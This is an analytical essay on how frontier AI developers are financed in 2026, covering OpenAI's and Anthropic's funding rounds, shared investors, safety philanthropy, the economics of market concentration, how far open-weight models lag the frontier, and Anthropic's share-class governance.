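In the autumn OpenAI tried to raise at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Technology shares fell while it was negotiating. By early November it had collected about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* said the total might reach $20 billion. The latest reported figure is $15 billion, from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC.

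Coatue Management, a technology investment firm, and T. Rowe Price invested in the first part of OpenAI's round. SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and a syndicate from the United Arab Emirates also invested. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia is among the reported investors. No investor made a commitment on the scale of those in March, and OpenAI raised about an eighth as much as it did then.

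In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes the shares it gives employees. At that rate, $15 billion covers about four months of losses.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic raised far more on the stock market in the same month. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, for a total of $81.3 billion. Asianet Newsable reports that this valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. The seven co-founders sold 23.65 million of the shares, worth almost $2 billion, so Anthropic itself raised about $79.4 billion before fees.

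Asianet Newsable counts a $26 billion private placement, a sale to selected buyers, as part of the $81.3 billion. The placement appears to be additional, because 980 million shares at $83 already come to $81.3 billion. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* adds the two together. On that basis, Anthropic stood to receive about $105 billion.

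The placement had seven buyers, and Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* gives the amount for each:

| Buyer | Investment | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Supplies chips and cloud computing |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Supplies chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Supplies chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Develops AI chips with Google |
| Micron | $1 billion | Makes memory chips |
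| Microsoft | $1 billion | Supplies cloud computing and sells Anthropic's models |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufactures advanced chips |

These shares carry no votes while the buyers hold them in that form. According to the prospectus, some of the money was part of an investment that Google had already promised.

It is less clear who bought the other $81.3 billion. Bankers gave existing backers priority, and Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent for individual investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If individuals bought that full share, they put in about $16 billion, slightly more than all the investors in OpenAI's autumn round combined.

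News reports called the sale the largest IPO in history. That is correct compared with SpaceX's basic offering of $75 billion, but SpaceX raised more counting its extra shares. More important for the second premise, a company that lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter raised over $100 billion in a few days. An organisation without large profits can raise half a year of a hyperscaler's budget if enough investors believe in it.

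### The investors that rival laboratories share

Several of the largest investors have put money into more than one frontier developer. Four of them back both OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion in March 2026 | $10 billion in November 2026, after a 2025 pledge of up to $10 billion |
| Amazon | $50 billion in March 2026, of which $35 billion is conditional | At least $8 billion by 2025 |
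| Microsoft | A stake worth $135 billion in late 2025 | $1 billion in November 2026, after a 2025 pledge of up to $5 billion |
| TSMC | Up to $0.5 billion approved | $0.5 billion in November 2026 |

Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud when Microsoft and Nvidia made their 2025 pledges. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic ajunge să valoreze 350 miliarde dolari* reports the pledges and the value of Microsoft's stake.

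Nvidia also invested $3 billion in Meta's share sale, bringing its 2026 commitments across three competing developers to $43 billion. AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in the sale. Google owns one frontier laboratory and finances another.

An investor with stakes in several laboratories loses less if one of them fails, and an investor that is also a supplier gains customers. Because the laboratories share investors, they have fewer independent sources of money than their lists of investors suggest. If Nvidia's profits fell sharply, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could all lose a funder at once.

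Gulf states invest on a smaller scale, at least directly. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in March and again in the autumn. The size of its investments is not public, but the three large investors and the individuals supplied all but at most $9 billion of the March round, so MGX cannot have supplied more than about 7 percent of it. The Emirati share of the autumn round could have been larger.

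S&P Global lists the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the governments that also use subsidies and partnerships to build AI capacity at home. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state, may also hold hyperscalers' shares and bonds. Their full contribution is therefore probably larger than the funding rounds show, but these rounds do not indicate that the leading laboratories depend on Gulf money to operate.

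### Philanthropy and safety funding

Philanthropists pay for almost none of the data centres. They fund some AI safety research, but the sums are tiny compared with those above. The Longterm Wiki page *Safety Spending at Scale* roughly estimates, as with the wiki's other figures, that philanthropic funders spent $150 million to $250 million on AI safety in 2025, while frontier laboratories spent $400 million to $700 million on their own safety work. OpenAI's autumn round would cover philanthropic safety funding at that rate for 60 to 100 years.

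*Safety Spending at Scale* also argues that, below roughly $10 billion a year, the supply of researchers limits AI safety work more than funding does. It counts about 2,000 to 3,500 people working full-time in the field. If researchers are the main shortage, a sudden large donation would mostly raise salaries until more people had trained.

Philanthropy could become a much larger source because charities and donors hold shares in the laboratories. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, holds 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion according to the wiki. That implies a value of $500 billion for all of OpenAI. At the autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, 26 percent would be worth $325 billion. But new investors dilute existing owners, and if the foundation's share shrank in proportion to the money raised in March and the autumn, it would now be about 22 percent,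 worth $275 billion.

To raise money from its stake in OpenAI, the foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or receive a dividend, and OpenAI still makes large losses. But if the foundation sold 1 percent of its stake each year, it would have about $2.75 billion to give away, at least 11 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025. It could also spend the money on other causes, such as health.

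Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to chief executive Dario Amodei. In November they sold shares worth nearly $2 billion before tax, 80 percent of which would be about $1.6 billion. That alone is more than the wiki's estimate of all AI safety spending worldwide in 2025, though the pledge does not commit them to fund AI safety or to give by a certain date. Anthropic has also reserved shares for matching charitable donations.

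If markets fell, most of this potential funding would lose value. Safety researchers who depend on it would then have less money at the same time as the laboratories.

### If investors lost confidence

If investors refused to lend any more to AI companies or buy new shares, but customers kept paying as before, the five large companies could keep building at close to the present pace by suspending dividends and buybacks. They could not reach the $1 trillion or more that analysts expect for 2027. At the rate of the first nine months of 2026, the five companies generate about $720 billion a year from their operations, almost exactly what the four hyperscalers plan to spend this year.

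The burden would fall unevenly across companies. The table compares each company's operating cash flow with its capital expenditure. The figures for Amazon come from IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and those for Oracle come from IBTimes UK's *Oracle Stock Under Pressure From Existing $125B Debt*. Operating cash flow for Microsoft and Alphabet is the sum of their free cash flow and capital expenditure.

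| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | $57.6 billion | $39 billion | 148% |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 94% |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 82% |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 80% |
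| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | $32 billion | $55.7 billion | 57% |

Microsoft's share would be 127 percent if the table included equipment acquired through finance leases. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would have to trim their plans or use savings. Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover a deficit like the third quarter's for many years. Oracle would have to make the deepest cuts and would still owe interest on its debt.

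Anthropic's position is stronger than its history of losses suggests. Its third-quarter operating loss was about 3 percent of its $17 billion in revenue, and it has since raised about $105 billion. Its weakness is its purchase and lease obligations, which Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* puts at about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay that only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors keep putting in money.

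OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns, so it would be the first leading laboratory to have to shrink once its savings ran out. If investors paid all of the $87 billion from March that carried no reported condition, the money would cover eight quarters of losses at the latest rate. But OpenAI plans to spend more on computing, which would use up the money sooner. SpaceX is also exposed, because its reported plan to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centres in 2027 would take more than three times what its IPO raised.

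If investors gave the laboratories less money, the hyperscalers' cash flow would also fall somewhat, because part of it comes from laboratories that pay with investors' money. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even if all of that went to the five hyperscalers, it would be only about 7 percent of the cash their operations generate. Oracle would lose far more than the others, because OpenAI accounts for a large share of its future contracts. Chip makers would also sell less and have less to invest in the laboratories.

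A milder version of this happened in the autumn. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, fell more than 5.8 percent in October, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Investors doubted that AI spending would pay off soon enough, and some feared tougher rules on data centres. They kept investing but became choosier. OpenAI's round came in at half its target and Oracle sold its new shares at an 11 percent discount, but Anthropic sold its shares above the advertised range.

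Investors have been choosy before, even in good years. S&P Global found that nine of the 14 generative AI start-ups that led the field at the beginning of 2024 had stalled two years later.

A deeper fall would probably leave frontier development more concentrated than it is now. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory could continue on their parent companies' advertising income, while OpenAI would have to find a rescuer or make its programme much smaller. The most likely rescuers are companies that still have cash, such as Microsoft, and perhaps sovereign wealth funds, which can wait longer than most investors for a return. If customers also stopped paying for AI, even the hyperscalers would have less reason to keep building, but they would still have income from their older businesses.

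## Whether the cost keeps other developers out

Around ten companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, but the second premise also requires that nobody could compete while spending much less. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites Shapiro's argument that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, because it can also rise when efficient firms win customers from weaker ones. The leaders' high spending is similarly ambiguous, since they might need to spend that much to compete, or they might do so because they have more money than their rivals.

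### How many developers a market can support

According to Korinek and Vipra, a developer pays a large sum to train an AI model, a much smaller sum to adapt it to each use, and very little for each answer it produces. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. A year later, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-4o, which was probably close to what they cost to produce. A developer with many customers can spread the cost of training over all of them, which gives it an advantage over a smaller rival with an equally good model.

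A simple textbook model shows how this limits the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a fixed total S each year, and N identical firms each choose how much to sell. Each firm then earns S ÷ N² before fixed costs. If each must also spend a fixed sum F every year, the market can support at most this many:

number of firms = √(S ÷ F)

For example, suppose customers spend $180 billion a year and keeping up with the frontier costs each developer $20 billion. Three developers would each earn $20 billion before that cost, just enough to cover it. If a fourth entered, each would earn only about $11 billion and lose money. Because the number of firms the market can support grows with the square root of its size, a market four times as large has room for only twice as many.

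Developers also choose how much to spend, and a larger market gives them a reason to spend more. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. A cost is sunk if a firm can't recover it by leaving the market. It is endogenous if firms raise it to win customers, as with advertising and research, and exogenous if technology sets it, as with the price of the smallest efficient factory. The table shows what happens as the market grows, both when firms raise their spending in this way and when they don't.

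| Customers' yearly spending | Fixed cost per developer | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | $20 billion | 3 |
| $720 billion | $20 billion | 6 |
| $720 billion | $80 billion | 3 |
| $720 billion | $180 billion | 2 |

If developers' spending grows as fast as the market, a larger market has no room for new developers. Sutton (2007; first published 1991) tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared markets with the two kinds of sunk cost and found support for most of his predictions. Where firms competed through advertising or research, the minimum level of concentration was higher and fell more slowly as the market grew. In relatively large markets, escalating spending blocked entry altogether.

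The cost of a frontier model and the expected market are both growing quickly, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which will grow faster. They also thought that competition in late 2024 was harsher than the textbook model assumes, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. If that continued, no developer would recover the cost of training, and all but one would eventually have to leave the market unless their products became more distinct.

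More developers exist today than their AI sales could pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. If each firm has fixed costs of $20 billion, the formula implies that the market can support only two. Including Google's AI sales would raise that number somewhat. Google and Meta can also pay for their laboratories from advertising, and others rely on investors. The number of frontier developers could therefore fall even if the technology didn't change.

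Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of digital platforms, when many firms entered and lost money before a few came to dominate. Some smaller AI developers have already given up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were an important reason for these deals.

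The comparison has limits because a chatbot, unlike a social network, is about as useful to one person whether or not anyone else uses it. Data from users can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by Gans showing that this can favour the firms that are behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

Sutton's mechanism also weakens if firms can learn from their rivals' research. Senyuta and Zigic, in *Managing Spillovers*, added this possibility to a model like his. In their model, as knowledge spreads more easily, the minimum level of concentration falls and eventually disappears. Whether the cost of AI keeps other developers out therefore depends a lot on how well a developer with little money can learn from one that has spent a great deal.

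### How far behind the followers are

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other language model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models that people preferred to the original GPT-4 in a widely used comparison. Korinek and Vipra also point to Elon Musk's company xAI, which had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. They take this as evidence that someone willing to spend enough can enter the market. This is somewhat reassuring about competition, but it doesn't help developers who lack Musk's access to money.

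Open-weight models are a better test, because many of them come from developers with much smaller budgets. These developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable chips can run and modify the model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score and uses it to measure how many months the best open models trail the best closed ones. It found that they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in October 2025.

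*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used a different method. It tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, and on long attacks against simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

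Most other estimates are also under a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more results.

| What the test measures | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| General capability, open-weight models in 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
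| Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| General capability, Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The scores are not precise enough to show whether the general lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a score of 151.6, with a range of uncertainty from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, in which case the true lag would be longer than the measured one.

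A short lag also doesn't mean that a follower will match today's best models within months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level. The second requires a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly behind the strongest American closed models.

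### What it costs to follow

Catch-up efficiency is how much less computing power a later developer needs to match an existing model. Pairs of models with nearly equal scores in Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how large this reduction is.

| Earlier model and score | Later open-weight model and score | Time between releases | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version), 142.2 | 3 months | 8 times |
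| Grok 4, 147.4 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | Over 6 months | 86 times |

Two pairs are too few to establish a rate, and the figure of 86 is especially doubtful because Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative and thinks xAI probably trained the model inefficiently. But even an eightfold reduction in three months is far faster than the two- to threefold annual improvement researchers have measured for algorithms in general. At the illustrative price of computing, the 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million.

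That covers one training run, and a follower has to pay for much more, so annual budgets are more informative. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was around $6.5 billion, so the two together must have spent less than about $650 million. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 the following June. Zhipu's spending has probably grown since 2025, and these figures leave out salaries. Even so, following the leaders by a few months seems to cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than tens of billions.

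Using a given level of capability is also becoming cheaper. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI reduced the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent while improving its models, according to Korinek and Vipra. That is at least a 4.5-fold reduction per year. AISI compared the prices of using pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. In another pair, GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, which may not cover the companies' costs, and V4-Pro did worse on the long attacks than its short-task results would suggest.

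Cheaper models are attracting customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes one software executive who says use of open-weight models surged because the flagship models are too expensive. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. However, low prices make entry less attractive because they reduce what a new developer can earn.

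Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is the most impressive example of a follower catching up. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios, Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on important tests. Those tests covered more than cyber skills, so the result does not directly contradict him. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, reports that the model came third on the Artificial Analysis index, although Moonshot had far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

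New laboratories have raised money too. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, written in 2025, recalls that a year earlier high costs seemed to have reduced the field to five "finalists". New companies then appeared that claimed to compete through talent instead of computing power. Sequoia invests in AI laboratories and has a reason to believe in them. FutureSearch has collected what several have raised:

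- Safe Superintelligence, about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia
- Reflection AI, about $4.6 billion, of which FutureSearch considers $2.1 billion firmly confirmed
- Thinking Machines, about $2 billion, plus an investment of unknown size from Nvidia
- Ineffable Intelligence, $1.1 billion
- AMI Labs, $1 billion

Their combined total of about $17 billion would cover four months of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. It is enough for several laboratories to follow the leaders or pursue an unusual idea, but not for any of them to match the leaders' spending for long. FutureSearch also lowered its forecasts of their fundraising because some may sell themselves early or take payment in computing credits.

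### What followers depend on

Following the leading developers is cheap partly because they have already paid to find out what works. Epoch AI considered three ways that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might make up the difference.

Other developers could find better algorithms. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to use less computing, and DeepSeek has produced several useful methods. But testing an idea also takes a lot of computing, and the leaders can offer better pay. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Many of the most important advances, including the design behind today's language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

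Other developers could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. But leaders can also copy followers, and open models make that easy. Copying also takes time, since a new training run might last three months even if the follower knows immediately what to do.

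Finally, they could train on the leaders' outputs, which people loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. The transfer works less well for smaller models. On a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

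By Epoch AI's rough estimate, distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The other two methods help leaders about as much as followers. A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power therefore probably can't compete at the frontier, though Epoch AI doesn't rule it out if someone finds a major new algorithm. Interconnects argues that distillation accounts for at most a small part of Kimi K3's success. If so, Moonshot's own researchers deserve more of the credit, and restricting access to the leaders' models would slow companies like Moonshot less than many people expect.

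Leaders could still make it harder for others to follow. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most laboratories shared their methods quite freely, but competition has since made them more secretive. Leaders could also keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave followers little to copy or distil from. Less knowledge would then spread between firms, which in Senyuta and Zigic's model raises the minimum level of concentration.

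### If progress speeds up

A lag of a few months may matter much more if AI progress accelerates, because the leader would gain far more capability in that time. Suppose a follower knows everything the leader knows but needs three months to train its own model. If the leader's research were ten times as fast as it is now, the leader would make as much progress in those three months as it would in 30 months at today's rate.

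A lead like that would decide the outcome only if the leader could use it to do something others could not undo, such as gaining a lasting military advantage. Followers could also catch up, as they have before, if the leader had to pause or ran out of easy improvements.

The main reason to expect such an acceleration is that AI may take over AI research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with better AI makes faster progress on its next model, which helps it build the one after that. If progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, the leader moves further ahead and could end up with a monopoly.

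Automating AI research would also raise the value of capital. A laboratory with ten times as much money can't now hire ten times as many excellent researchers, because few people have the skills and it takes years to train more. That scarcity helps new companies with well-known founders. For example, David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, raised $1.1 billion for his company Ineffable Intelligence. If AI systems could do researchers' work, a laboratory could get more research done by buying more chips, and it could spend the money it now pays researchers on computing. A talented team without many chips would lose most of its advantage.

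Laboratories' own figures on automation are hard to interpret. Google announced in 2024 that AI generated more than 25 percent of its new code. That figure is out of date, because AI has become much better at programming since then. It also doesn't measure how much faster research had become, since researchers also choose problems, wait for experiments and interpret results. Even if AI did a quarter of all research work instantly, research would be only about 33 percent faster.

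Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and this doubles the amount of research its AI systems can do. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research, it will take nine months, and later doublings will be faster still. If it requires three times as much, it will take 18 months, and progress will slow.

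The need to run experiments can also weaken the loop. Epoch AI reports that laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If doubling the number of AI researchers raised useful research by only 40 percent, the nine-month doubling in the example would take almost 13 months. The loop would then slow down unless the laboratory also bought more chips. This bottleneck would make a runaway lead less likely, but it would favor whoever could pay for the most experiments.

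The record so far does not show a self-sustaining loop. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that leaders' use of AI in their own research might have a noticeable effect but was not "game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years. If leaders were already pulling away, the lag should have grown clearly, but Epoch AI's general measure of the lag rose by only a month between October 2025 and May 2026, and AISI's cyber measure fell. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because followers can use the leaders' public models in their own research, and the leaders may have better models that they have not released.

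### Reaching it first, reaching it later and using it widely

Capital most clearly limits who can reach transformative AI first, because beating the current leaders with today's methods probably takes tens of billions of dollars a year. A smaller developer could still win with a new algorithm, so having less capital makes winning less likely but not impossible. Capital would matter much more if AI systems replaced researchers and the supply of good ideas depended mainly on chips.

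Capital restricts followers far less. DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with an eighth of the computing. If a follower could match the first transformative model with the same saving, and that model's training run cost $10 billion, the follower's run would cost $1.25 billion. Experiments and staff would add to that, but many large companies and governments could afford it.

If the leader kept its system and methods secret, followers would have to wait for general progress. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and chips give 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, the same run would cost about $1 billion after two years. The wait could be longer, because secrecy might also slow the improvement in algorithms. The second premise is therefore much weaker if several developers can reach transformative AI within a few years of one another and the first has not used its lead to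 stop the rest.

Using transformative AI across the economy takes a lot of capital, whoever develops it. At V4-Pro's price of $0.28 for one of AISI's cyber tasks, a billion such tasks a day would cost about $100 billion a year. At GLM-5.2's price of $6.12, they would cost over $2 trillion a year. But if the weights are public, thousands of companies can split the cost, each buying or renting enough chips for its own work. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, so some uses may not need a data centre.

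A developer that keeps its weights private has to own or rent enough chips to serve all its customers, though their payments can cover much of the cost. If it can't afford the data centres, it can let a cloud company run the model in return for a share of the revenue. It would then reach more customers but depend on the cloud company's terms.

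## Whether investors control AI companies

The third premise is that the organisations that supply or spend the capital make the decisions about AI. Investors have given OpenAI and Anthropic hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly in exchange for shares or notes that convert into shares. A share normally gives its owner a claim on profits (cash-flow rights) and a vote (voting rights), but a company can sell the claim without the vote. Investors without a vote need some other way to influence which models a company trains, what safeguards it adds, who may use the models and when it stops.

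### How ownership and control come apart

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). In 44 percent of them, shares were so widely scattered that managers had control. No shareholder had enough votes to replace the managers, or enough at stake to make watching them worthwhile. In another 21 percent, someone without a majority of the shares kept control through a legal device such as non-voting stock. Several AI companies now use such devices.

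Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), started from the fact that no contract can cover every situation, so someone must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. They called this a residual control right, and defined owning an asset as having such rights over it. An investor can contract for specific terms, such as a licence to use a laboratory's models. But if a model turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw, the company's board normally decides what to do. On this account, the power to appoint directors matters more to someone who wants control than a large claim on profits does.

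Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton added that control can change hands with performance, in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). Suppose a founder needs $10 billion from an investor. The business is equally likely to do well or badly, and the founder cares about some things besides profit, so the two would run it differently. The investor's return then depends on who decides:

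| Who decides | Return if the business does well | Return if it does badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the founder | $16 billion | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| Always the investor | $18 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| The founder, unless the business does badly | $16 billion | $6 billion | $11 billion |

If the founder always decided, the investor would lose money on average and so would refuse the deal. Giving the investor control in bad times is enough to make the deal worthwhile, and the founder keeps control in good times. Debt works similarly, because a lender can usually step in only when the borrower fails to pay. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg's *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) found the same pattern in 213 venture capital investments. Venture capitalists typically gained control if a company did badly and gave up some of it if the company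 did well.

The same example helps explain why founders do well in a boom. If the investor came to expect $20 billion in good times under the founder, permanent founder control would return $11 billion on average, and the investor would accept it. Investors competing for shares have even less reason to insist on votes.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains how one person can have the right to make a decision while another makes it in practice. A boss who knows less than a subordinate will usually approve the subordinate's proposals, provided their interests are close enough. This happens more often when the boss has more to oversee. The directors of an AI company can refuse to release a model, but most of what they know about its risks comes from the managers and researchers who built it.

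### What Anthropic's shareholders can vote on

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed just before the IPO, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
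| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of votes on general matters, from a single share |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

How many votes did the public buy? Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon has 14.7 percent of all the stock and 33.9 percent of Class N. Since Amazon owns 1.92 billion shares, there must be about 13.06 billion in total, of which 5.66 billion are Class N and the other 7.4 billion Class A. Those percentages assumed that 825 million shares would be on sale. Anthropic (2026) raised the number to 980 million, which brings Class A to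 about 7.55 billion. The total then comes to roughly the 13.2 billion in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The votes follow in two steps:

980 million ÷ 7.55 billion = 13 percent of Class A

13 percent × 49.9 percent = 6.5 percent of general votes

The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares from the company, Anthropic (2026) announced. That made 1.127 billion shares, for which buyers paid $93.5 billion. The founders' holdings come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and add up to about 1.67 billion Class A shares, including a small number of options and unvested shares. With the larger sale, the division is roughly this:

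| Holder | Share of the stock | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 12.5% | 61% |
| Buyers of the shares sold in the IPO | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Other Class A holders | 37% | 32% |
| Class N holders | 42% | 0% |

The founders have 61 percent of the votes, with 50.1 percent from the Class F share and about 11 percent from their Class A shares. Without the Class F share, they would have about 22 percent.

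The buyers' share of the votes is only slightly smaller than their share of the stock, because much of the other stock has no vote. But they cannot change a result when the founders agree, because all the shareholders other than the founders hold only 39 percent of the votes combined. Amazon and Google gave up more voting power than the buyers did, since each has a larger economic stake than the seven founders combined but no general vote. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes, but it chose to keep a cap on how much it can own.

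Selling more shares would not weaken the founders' majority. The Class F share's votes rise with the number of Class A votes, so if Anthropic issued a billion new Class A shares, Class F would gain slightly more than a billion votes. Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, and Class F would also gain votes to offset those.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore direct it, though four founders own only about 7 percent of the stock. The seven do not include Benjamin Mann, whom people often describe as a co-founder. Ordinary shareholders could decide the outcome only if the founders cannot reach a majority. In that case, Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A, subject to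 a quorum.

### Who can overrule the trust

The founders' general votes elect only a minority of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the rest, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trust has formal control of the board because it can replace directors who run the company or set its strategy badly. It does neither job itself, and it depends on the founders for much of its information.

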